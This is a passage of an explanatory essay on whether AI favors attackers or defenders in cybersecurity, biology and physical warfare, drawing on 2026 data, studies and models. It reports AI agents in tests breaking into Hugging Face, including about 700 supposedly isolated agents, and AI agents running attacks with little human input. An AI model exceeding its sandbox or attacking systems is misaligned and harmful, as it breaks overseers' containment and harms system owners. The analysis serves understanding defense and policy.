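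Some defenses don't require finding the flaws. A utility can disconnect a power station's controls from the internet. Programmers can rewrite software in a language that rules out a whole class of errors, including those nobody has found yet. These measures are slow and expensive, but they work even against attackers with better AI.

The leader's advantage from these 30 flaws may also be temporary. If a freely available model can find them eight months later, defenders can fix them then. But the leader may already have a newer model that finds others, so a defender that stays eight months behind could eventually fix each flaw and still always be exposed to the leader.

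Different methods may find different flaws. When Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing, people who tested and inspected software by hand consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. But the gap between human experts and the tools of 2019 is weak evidence of how much two recent AI models differ, and measurements of what those models find are better evidence.

### Shared tools, new code and slow repairs

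The zero-day model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so fixing it does little to reduce the attacker's stock of flaws. A 2017 study by the research organization RAND supported this claim, but not conclusively. In the model, his argument holds when both sides find a small share of the flaws. Fixing 1 percent of all flaws removes only 1 percent of the attacker's stock, while fixing 90 percent removes 90 percent of it.

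If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may find more of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that this overlap would help the defender, though how much depends on how the attacker's effort compares with the defender's. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in exactly the same order. If each then has an effort of 50, the attacker gets no zero-days, compared with 25 when discoveries are unrelated. But an attacker with an effort of 60 against the defender's 20 still gets 40, compared with 48. Shared tools therefore protect well against equal or weaker attackers but do little against one that is far ahead. They make power depend more on being at the frontier, because only attackers who are ahead of the defender find flaws it has missed.

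A second simplification is to ignore new flaws, which programmers add with almost every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that defense would win in the long run if defenders could find large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. If updates add ten flaws a month and the defender finds eight, the backlog grows by two a month, however thorough the last big search was. So the defender's AI has to be fast enough to keep up with new flaws, and faster still if AI also lets programmers produce more code. Defenders have an advantage here because they can search their code before they release it, when attackers usually can't see it.

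The model also covers only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the same pattern over several rounds but had not explored this in depth.

Finally, the model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Suppose an organization finds ten flaws a week and takes six weeks to fix each one. At any moment, it has 60 known, unfixed flaws. An AI that finds 20 a week would raise that number to 120 unless the repairs also got faster. Such an organization would benefit more from installing fixes faster than from using a better AI to find flaws. The speed of installation often depends more on staff and procedures than on having the best AI.

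### Can a single step ahead be decisive?

A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, even if the leader's AI can do things that other AI can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) made this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes the view that states should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before their rivals do. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains. Supporters of a race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.

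Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagined AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. They wrote that supporters of racing seem to assume there is some level *N* at which an actor dominates everyone at level *N* − 1. Perhaps no single step is enough, and an actor would need to be at something like level 30 to dominate rivals at level 15.

They also gave reasons to think that such a wide gap would be hard to open. Adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it easier to catch up than to move ahead. Rivals can train models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, and may also be able to steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival state that feared losing might also sabotage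 the leader's data centers.

Easy cyberattacks can spread power as well as concentrate it, because the leader can break into its rivals' networks but they can also steal the AI that made it the leader. Easy defense could protect weaker actors' networks while preserving the leader's advantage, since its model would also be safe from theft. Stealing a model only helps so much, though, because the thief also needs enough chips and skilled people to run and improve it.

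The argument about levels gives a good reason to doubt sudden dominance, but steady progress in capability can still have abrupt effects. Suppose that AI at each level finds two flaws that AI at the level below can't. A rival one level behind then has two flaws it can't fix, and a rival 15 levels behind has 30. Two flaws may be harmless, or they may be enough to shut down the electricity grid. In a contest with a very high *m*, one ordinary step in capability could also be decisive.

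The number of levels a rival is behind also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI gains a level every six months, a rival that is six months behind is one level behind. If AI starts to speed up its own development and gains a level every 12 days, the same rival is about fifteen levels behind. Researchers call this possibility an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that it would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government or company would hold the decisive advantage. That is a good reason for the leader not to race, but weaker actors could still be dominated by an AI that nobody controls.

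They did not consider any of these points conclusive. They concluded that a decisive advantage is not inevitable and is less likely than supporters of racing suggest.

### Copying the leader's strategy

Weaker actors might also hold on to power by copying what stronger ones do. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the assumption that for any strategy an AI that doesn't share human goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with their own AI could use a similar strategy to gain about as much influence.

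The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as tic-tac-toe has no sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too. In terms of contest success functions, the assumption is that the contest is symmetric, meaning that if two sides swapped resources, they would also swap their chances of success.

If this assumption is right, ruthless actors have no built-in advantage over others with the same resources. But it gives no assurance to a country with a tenth of the leader's resources, unless about nine similar countries join it.

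It also has exceptions, several of which involve attack. Knowing how to carry out an attack doesn't protect anyone from it, so if the leader can disable all its rivals in a single strike, a rival with the same weapon has to strike first or be able to strike back. Threats favor whoever has less to lose. An actor that doesn't care whether a region survives is much more willing to carry out a threat to destroy it than one that wants people to live there. Similarly, a company that skips safety tests may release a model months earlier, and a careful rival can match that speed only by becoming less careful.

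In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai added that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its users' judgment would repeat their mistakes, and an AI with its own goals would exploit those mistakes. Wei Dai therefore thought it unjustified to assume by default that copying succeeds, and suggested treating successful copying as a goal. Christiano answered that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument. He also worried that people would hand their resources to an AI that turned out not to share their goals.

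This disagreement affects whether anyone should want power to be concentrated. Wei Dai wrote that if copying can't be made to work, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to take over the world and prevent dangerous AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to do so together. So an actor has a reason to try to become the leader if it believes that good enough AI will not protect it.

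## Is AI favoring attackers or defenders in cybersecurity?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but nobody has shown whether it favors attackers or defenders overall. So far it has mostly helped organizations that can fix their systems quickly and endangered those that can't. Cybersecurity is the first field where people can test claims about AI and the offense-defense balance against real data, because hacking happens on computers, where AI can practice and researchers can count some of the results.

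Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how better AI would affect each. He found no single answer, partly because AI would strengthen some arguments and weaken others, and partly because "advantage" could refer to cost, destruction, coercion or stolen information. He called his assessments preliminary.

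### The main arguments on each side

One of Lohn's arguments for defenders is that they design the environment in which attackers have to operate. They decide which machines connect to the internet, who can open which files and what software to run. They can keep the most dangerous systems offline, as countries do with nuclear arsenals, and keep backups and manual controls for the rest. AI could extend this advantage by helping programmers write software that is provably secure in some respects, which would leave fewer ways in even for an attacker with superhuman AI.

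Defenders can also use more powerful AI inside their own networks than intruders can. A company can run a large model on its own servers and give it all the activity logs. An intruder has to use a program small enough to hide on the victim's machine, or send data out to a larger model and risk detection. Defenders lose this advantage when the target is published source code, since attackers can search it on their own computers.

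The best-known argument that AI favors attackers is that they need to succeed only once. Lohn imagined a defender whose AI finds and blocks a million methods of attack, while the attacker's AI finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand isn't among the million, the attacker has a way in. Suppose the attacker's thousand are a random sample of all possible methods. If the defender has blocked 99.9 percent of all methods, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one that works. At 99.99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. It is zero if the defender's AI finds every method that the attacker's does.

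Defenders answer that an attacker has to get past every barrier. Both claims are true. An attacker can fail many times, but a successful attempt has to get through the firewall, the antivirus software and the monitoring. An attacker with a 63 percent chance of beating each of three independent barriers beats all three only 25 percent of the time. Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker's methods.

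Attackers also have the advantage of being able to tolerate mistakes. An attacker whose tool crashes can usually try again. Defenders need to keep their systems running, so they can't restart them every time a fix comes out or risk installing a fix that crashes them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted many other businesses.

### Why attackers may get more out of AI

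Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), developed this last point in September 2026, arguing that attackers' problems are mostly technical and defenders' mostly political, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works, so an AI agent can keep trying until it does. A defender often can't tell whether a change to a network prevented anything. The change might also shut down part of the business, so a person has to decide whether to make it and answer for the result. Chismon concluded that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

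Chismon's argument is strongest for live networks. It applies less to finding and fixing flaws in code, where defenders also have a clear test: an exploit that worked before the fix should fail afterward, and the program should still do its job. He still advised defenders to use AI agents, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing threat reports. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes joint work with the NCSC on how AI could greatly improve defense.

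Caleb Withers raised a different problem in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power every time someone uses it. Suppose searching one program thoroughly for vulnerabilities with the best model costs $20,000. A bank that runs 500 programs would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could choose five and spend $100,000. Defenders may therefore be unable to afford the best AI everywhere they need it, even if they are much richer than the attacker.

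Withers also expected AI to carry out whole attacks without humans. Sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which is partly why hacking played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Faster attacks would be easier to coordinate with an invasion. By November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) described agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input as an emerging trend.

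Technology companies have issued similar warnings. Markovic (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI is giving attackers a head start, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes a shift toward autonomous attacks. Both companies see many attacks but also sell protection against them, so their attack counts are more useful than their marketing claims.

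### What only defenders can do

Searching code with AI before its release has already helped defenders in at least one case. Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it before it was released to the public.

A software maker can also write one fix for all its customers, which weakens Withers's argument about cost. If 10,000 banks use a program, its maker can pay for a single $20,000 search, or $2 per bank. The argument still applies to software that a bank writes for itself.

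Defenders also outnumber attackers and gain more from sharing what they learn. When one company discovers a new method of attack, it can warn others, often automatically. Attackers who share their tools on hacking forums risk showing them to defenders. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thought that finding it first may have prevented this.

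### A contest between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested how well AI agents attack and defend. In each of 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking competitions, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all based on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. Teams lost points if their services stopped working.

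| Result | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept all services running and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers when success meant only fixing a flaw. When defenders also had to keep their services running, there was no statistically significant difference between the two success rates. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep all their services running, and defending agents often caused outages by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Chismon described the same problem.

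The study is too small to establish that attack and defense are equally hard. With 46 teams, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in favor of defenders who keep services running to 22 points in favor of attackers. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more, because breaking in takes several steps. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the seven researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. The model dates from May 2025, and newer agents may break fewer things.

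### What happened in 2026

People found far more security flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). In September, experts expected about 96,000 for the whole year. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. Clubic also reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), more than it had fixed in any earlier full year.

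Martin wrote in September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Figures Google published eight days later showed some increase. Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

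VulnCheck uses a broader count that includes old flaws attackers have only recently begun to use. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent over the same period, so newly exploited flaws fell to 1.4 percent of published ones, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023.

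That falling share does not mean there are fewer attacks. If defenders find twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls by half. The number of exploited flaws can also rise sharply while the share stays steady. Clubic reported that the share was still near 1.4 percent in November, when the total number of flaws had passed 100,000. If that percentage applies to the whole year up to then, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws, roughly 900 of them after June. VulnCheck's judgment from around July that AI's impact had been "real but modest" may therefore be out of date.

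Attackers don't seem to favor software flaws found with AI over other flaws. VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. Flaws found with AI may be more serious, though. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google found them more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine.

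### Fixes can help attackers

AI seems to help attackers most after a flaw becomes public. Once a fix is released, anyone can locate the flaw by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. AI can do this quickly and help build an attack on people who haven't installed the fix. Google's researchers thought attackers might find this easier than discovering zero-days, which are flaws that don't yet have a fix. They attributed the rise in exploited flaws to the rapid use of dangerous known flaws rather than a surge in new ones. The number of exploited zero-days had been fairly stable before 2026. Google counted 90 in 2025, within its five-year range of 60 to 100, according to TechInformed.

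VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. But the number of flaws exploited within the first month stayed at about 200, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

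In a case from February, an AI agent from a company called Hacktron AI found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, and the discovery became public. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days and five more within a week. The discovery helped customers who installed the fix on the first day, but it may have made things worse for those who took a month, since attackers might not otherwise have known about the flaw. Finding more flaws makes an organization that is slow to install fixes safer only if attackers would have found them anyway.

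Many flaws never get a fix that anyone can install. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in other people's software with its model Claude, and in May it opened a public ledger and announced 23,019 findings. At mid-year, VulnCheck counted only 126 that had become published flaws, one of which attackers had used. By November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 percent of the flaws in those two groups, so a better model would mainly add to the flaws waiting for a fix.

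These figures miss attacks that nobody notices. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. If a leading AI company did not stop hundreds of its own agents in time, ordinary companies probably overlook some intrusions too. The counts also don't distinguish a flaw used against one company from a flaw used against thousands. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for measuring how good generative AI is at attack or defense.

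### Who is exposed

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argued that the average balance matters little to most companies. It distinguished "leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. A government survey found that only 40 percent of British businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 32 percent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. At that pace, most of them would still be exposed well after all six groups had begun to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw.

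Many such companies have escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one-in-five chance of earning a $10,000 ransom, for an average return of $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 of labor, a criminal will choose another target. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the company becomes a profitable target even though its defenses are no worse. Murphy and Stone also expected AI to let less skilled people carry out attacks and to make attackers harder to identify.

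The breach at the credit bureau Equifax shows why better tools alone may not help. In March 2017, the makers of a program that Equifax used announced a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax began installing it within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had found weaknesses in how the company installed fixes and recommended automated tools and a full inventory of its systems. Equifax had a security department but didn't follow those recommendations.

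Lohn described how AI could narrow the gap. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small company could protect itself as well as a large one does today, and might even be harder to attack than the large one because it has fewer systems to defend. This is plausible for companies whose problem is a shortage of experts. A company like Equifax would also have to either let the AI make changes, risking the outages Chismon described, or rent its software from a provider that installs fixes for it, and depend on that provider.

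So far, the evidence fits Murphy and Stone's concern better than the idea that AI is producing brilliant new attacks. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, which suggested that AI was making familiar attacks faster and more numerous without replacing them. GAO described a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. Martin reported that AI models from four companies reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

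These weaknesses spread power more than they concentrate it. If a water utility leaves a known flaw unpatched for months, criminals, activists and many governments can all get in, and having the best AI gives an attacker little extra advantage. A lead in AI matters more against a well-defended target, such as a military network with no easy openings. The same country may have both kinds of system, so many actors may be able to interrupt its water supply while only the one with the best AI can read its military plans.

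## Do biology and physical warfare tilt the same way?

Attackers probably have the advantage in biology today, but in physical warfare a well-prepared defender still has the advantage over a similarly capable invader. AI may help plan both kinds of attack, but many of the defenses are physical things that AI can't copy.

A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, but someone has to make and deliver every vaccine, shelter and interceptor missile. If AI cut vaccine design from two months to two days and testing, manufacturing and delivery still took ten months, the whole process would shrink only from twelve months to about ten.

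The offense-defense balance also depends on whether the attack copies itself. In cybersecurity, attacks and fixes are equally easy to copy. In ground war, neither tanks nor fortifications copy themselves. Biology is the worst of the three for the defender, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself while every dose of vaccine has to come from a factory.

Software fixes are easy to copy, but that doesn't guarantee protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in critical infrastructure as well as biology, partly because operators may leave software flaws unfixed for decades. Still, a fix for the software often exists, while a disease may have no cure.

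### How strong is the case that biology favors attackers?

In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, but on biology they report only that one study suggests attackers currently have the advantage. Casey Aveggio and three co-authors wrote that study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), for RAND.

According to Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), the RAND study describes five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can make and distribute vaccines. Producing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, but defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can fail and try again, while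 a single defensive failure could be catastrophic. The fifth difference favors defenders, who have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret.

A count of four to one doesn't show how large each advantage is. If hardly anyone who wants a biological weapon can get the skills and equipment to make one, the defenders' single advantage could outweigh the attackers' four. The cost comparison also overstates the attackers' advantage, since countries need vaccine factories and disease monitoring for natural epidemics anyway. And a secret group risks discovery each time it fails.

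Other writers also think biology favors attack. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thought future technology might shift it. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that adversaries can design and deploy engineered threats in weeks, while traditional countermeasures can take years. Its author, whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, asks Congress to restore funding for the same kind of research. Weeks may be realistic for a state laboratory, and there is now some direct evidence about beginners.

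### A trial with 153 beginners

AI already seems to match experts on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. But lab work also takes skills that people usually learn through practice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the practical part. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.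 The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). AI users got further through the intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

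This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder with or without AI. Trained scientists might benefit more, since they can recognize when an AI's answer is wrong. The newest models in the trial are also now more than a year old, which is a long time in AI development.

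AI tools built for biology may matter more to experts than chatbots do to beginners. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3 percent of 375 such tools surveyed had any safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan for reducing the danger. The plan's lead author said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. The plan's main concern is open tools and data from universities, but restricting these would also slow medical research.

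### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Defenders can prepare for many pathogens at once. *The four pillars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes masks and other protective equipment, barriers and sterilization in buildings, early-warning systems that can detect an unknown disease, and rapid development of treatments and vaccines. A mask or an air filter can block a pathogen that nobody has identified. Even if there are countless possible pathogens, they can enter the human body in only a few ways, so defenders could conceivably cover every route.

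These defenses can stop an outbreak without being perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, and masks and cleaner air each cut transmission in half, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined a far more contagious disease, with each person infecting 18 others. The same two measures would reduce this only to 4.5, and stopping the outbreak would require blocking more than 94 percent of transmission. The effect of masks is also uncertain. Randomized trials of masks and hand washing against influenza have not shown a substantial reduction in transmission, though people might use better masks more consistently if the disease were deadlier.

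Early detection helps because outbreaks grow quickly. If cases double every week, finding an outbreak four weeks earlier means facing a sixteenth as many cases. Buterin thought analysis of social media and other public information might have revealed COVID-19 about a month sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says AI can help identify pathogens from genetic data and decide where to test wastewater, but incomplete databases and uneven coverage limit what it can find. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds that AI could help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

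Air filters protect everyone in a room without monitoring anyone. Buterin said that many such measures need no authoritarian powers and would cost governments perhaps $5 billion at most, but that interest in them faded after 2022. If these measures work, they weaken the argument that only the kind of surveillance Bostrom described could protect the world from engineered disease.

Vaccines could concentrate power. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) calls for AI that can design treatments on demand and for factories that can switch to emergency production within days. A country with both could protect its own people first and decide who gets the remaining doses. Countries without such factories would depend on it even if they had equally good AI.

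### What superior intelligence can't do on a battlefield

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that AI would let its owner win easily on the ground. He gives two main reasons in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

The first is that capable opponents avoid being predictable. Suppose an army can invade through either of two mountain passes, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfect strategist will pick the undefended pass only half the time. Weisiger's real example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded through deception but was a huge gamble. If French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. AI might find an attacker's best available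 option, but that option would still be risky.

The second reason is firepower. An attacker has to gather its forces to break through, which makes them easy to destroy. Defenders can spread out, take cover and give up some ground to gain time. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense," and so expects attackers to suffer heavy losses even if AI finds the way through that minimizes them.

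One reply is that AI wouldn't have to guess which pass the defender had chosen, because it could combine images and signals from thousands of sensors to find out. The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 show how much this kind of information matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe recount that the Allies used a long disinformation campaign to make Germany spread its forces among many possible landing sites, and still suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders. If Germany had known where they would land, it could have concentrated its troops there. AI that sees through deception would therefore have helped the defender in 1944 and the attacker at the two passes.

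Another reply is that AI could act too fast for people to respond, for example by directing swarms of drones that overwhelm a position before its commander understands what is happening. Weisiger accepts that speed would be a real advantage. But he thinks AI well short of human-level general intelligence could provide much of it, so rivals without the most advanced systems could have it too. He also expects any successful weapon to prompt countermeasures.

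His evidence is Ukraine, where both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. This shows that armies adapt, but he gives no figures for how far or how fast troops have advanced, so it doesn't establish that drones have made attacking harder. They plausibly have, because drones that can spot and hit anything in the open do the most damage to the side that has to leave cover, which is usually the attacker.

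Drones have also helped Ukraine at sea. Buterin said in 2024 that Ukraine had destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet very cheaply without having a navy of its own. The strikes were attacks, but their overall effect was defensive because they made it harder for Russia to threaten Ukraine's coast. Cheap drones let a weaker country keep a stronger one from using the sea, even if the weaker country can't control the sea itself.

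### When robots come off an assembly line

Mass production is a more serious challenge to Weisiger's argument than brilliant strategy is. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that copying software costs very little and that factories may be able to ramp up production of some robots unusually quickly. They cite the military analyst Paul Scharre's suggestion that armies might one day deploy "billions" of drones.

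In their invasion model, large numbers eventually help the defender, because only so many troops fit at each point along the front. But the model covers only one round of fighting. Suppose a defender holds a point with half a unit, and the attacker sends the maximum of one unit. Under the model's rules, the two forces destroy each other. If the attacker sends another full unit the next day and the defender has replaced only 0.2, then 0.6 of a unit breaks through. The defender could move troops from elsewhere, but that would open gaps. Over a long war, the side that replaces its losses faster can wear down a defense that looked impenetrable on the first day.

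Weisiger makes a related point, that the rate of resupply limits what an army with advanced AI could achieve. He treats this as a reason for skepticism, and for now it is, because a lead in AI doesn't come with a lead in factories. That would change if AI also let the leader build factories much faster than anyone else.

Weisiger's reassurance applies mainly to advanced militaries. He expects AI to widen the gap between armies that can use it well and those that can't, a gap already clear in the Iraq War. A small country with an outdated army may therefore fall further behind many stronger neighbors, no matter which of them has the best model.

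### Missiles and swarms

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought a warship firing interceptors at missiles meets three of their four conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling. An intercepted missile does no harm, inaccurate interceptors leave gaps, and a single missile that gets through can do damage. They doubted it could meet the fourth, saturation, because the many interceptors required would obstruct or hit one another.

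Without saturation, larger salvos help the attacker. If *A* missiles attack and the defender fires *D* interceptors, divided equally among them, the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. Suppose *P* is 80 percent, *Q* is 100 percent, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of getting through. Ten missiles score an average of 0.4 hits, and 100 missiles score 4, even though the ship has also fired ten times as many interceptors.

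Better AI could change this by making interceptors more accurate. If *P* rises to 95 percent, an attack by 100 missiles would land only 0.25 hits on average. But the attacker can also use AI to make missiles that dodge. A lead matters here, as it did for battleships, because one side's machines have to defeat the other's.

Defenders have a more realistic chance of reaching saturation against drone swarms than against missiles, because defending drones can hover in place, coordinate closely and fight several attackers one after another, while an interceptor missile gets one chance. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this outcome "plausible but far from certain." They expected growing swarms to help attackers until defenders reach that point.

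The success of a drone defense depends heavily on whether its drones survive their encounters with attackers. If each one destroys an attacker and is destroyed with it, 10,000 defenders can stop at most 10,000 attackers, and a rich enough opponent will send more. Garfinkel and Dafoe also noted that guns or other weapons might matter more than defensive swarms. They wrote in 2019, when no military was known to be developing swarms that carried weapons, so their analysis is a better guide to what to look for than to the current balance between attack and defense.

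### When strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that an advantage for attackers in one domain isn't a disaster in itself, because "defence-dominant domains can compensate for offence-dominant domains." He gave the example of cannons, which made castles useless but didn't clearly give attackers the advantage in war as a whole. In the comments, a reader objected that good cybersecurity does nothing to stop a biological attack, and asked how Buterin could call the balance of physical warfare unclear when nuclear weapons exist.

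Which of them is right depends on how many defenses the attacker has to beat. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in biology, a 50 percent chance in cyberspace and a 5 percent chance on the ground, with each outcome independent of the others. If the attacker must succeed in all three, its chance is about 2 percent, because the strong ground defense makes up for the other two. If success in any one is enough, its chance is about 95 percent.

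Conquest is closer to the first case. An invader may disable a country's networks but still has to defeat the army and hold the territory, so Buterin's claim is reasonable when the danger is foreign rule. Mass destruction is closer to the second case, and the reader's objection holds, because someone who only wants to kill people can choose whichever domain has the weakest defenses. Blackmail can also work through a single domain if the victim believes the threat and has no good response.

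If AI makes cybersecurity cheap, a government can sometimes spend the savings on defenses in other domains, such as air filters. This only helps where a workable defense exists and needs funding, so the savings can't buy a vaccine that nobody has developed.

Defenses in different domains can also fail together. A cyberattack might shut down the radar that guides interceptors or the factory that makes vaccines, so a weakness in software can also weaken defenses against missiles and disease. Weisiger thinks that disconnecting critical systems from outside networks limits this danger, since even a very capable AI would have no reliable way in. But disconnection doesn't remove the danger entirely, since Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the facility's control systems were not connected to the internet.

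## Can a weaker state deter an AI leader by threatening retaliation?

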